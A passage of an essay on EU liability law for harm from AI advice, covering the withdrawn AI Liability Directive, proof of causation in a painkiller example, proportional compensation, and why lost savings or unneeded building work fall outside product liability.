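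The European Union also considered separate liability rules for AI, but the proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible when several companies contribute to one AI product. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring the rules back, and that one Green member compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house.

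The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes a right to compensation for damage that a defective product has caused. The owner of a charger that explodes can see both the damage and its cause, but AI advice can make both hard to establish.

In the painkiller example, the harm is physical and easy to see, but the chance that the advice caused any particular bleed is one in six. A court that asked whether the advice had more likely than not caused the bleed would reject all 12 claims from every 1,000 people, although the advice had caused two of the bleeds. The advice would have to more than double the risk before a typical patient could win. Even a court willing to presume causation in technically complicated cases would need some reason to think the advice was a likely cause.

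A court could instead award every patient a sixth of her losses. If each bleed did €60,000 of harm, the company would pay 12 people €10,000 each. The €120,000 total equals the harm its advice caused, so the company would have the right incentive to prevent that harm, even though nobody knew which two patients it had harmed. But somebody would first have to run the study with 86,000 people to work out the one-sixth figure.

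The saver with the bad pension plan has lost only money, so the directive would not help her even if she could prove the advice was bad. She also has nothing to claim for until she discovers the loss, which may be in 2056.

The homeowner who strengthened sound foundations has also lost money, and probably doesn't know it. Suppose the law made the company pay whenever its system called a crack harmless and the wall then moved. The company would pay nothing for unnecessary building work, because the customers who bought that work would have no visible damage. So it would have a reason to make the system recommend stronger foundations to almost everyone.
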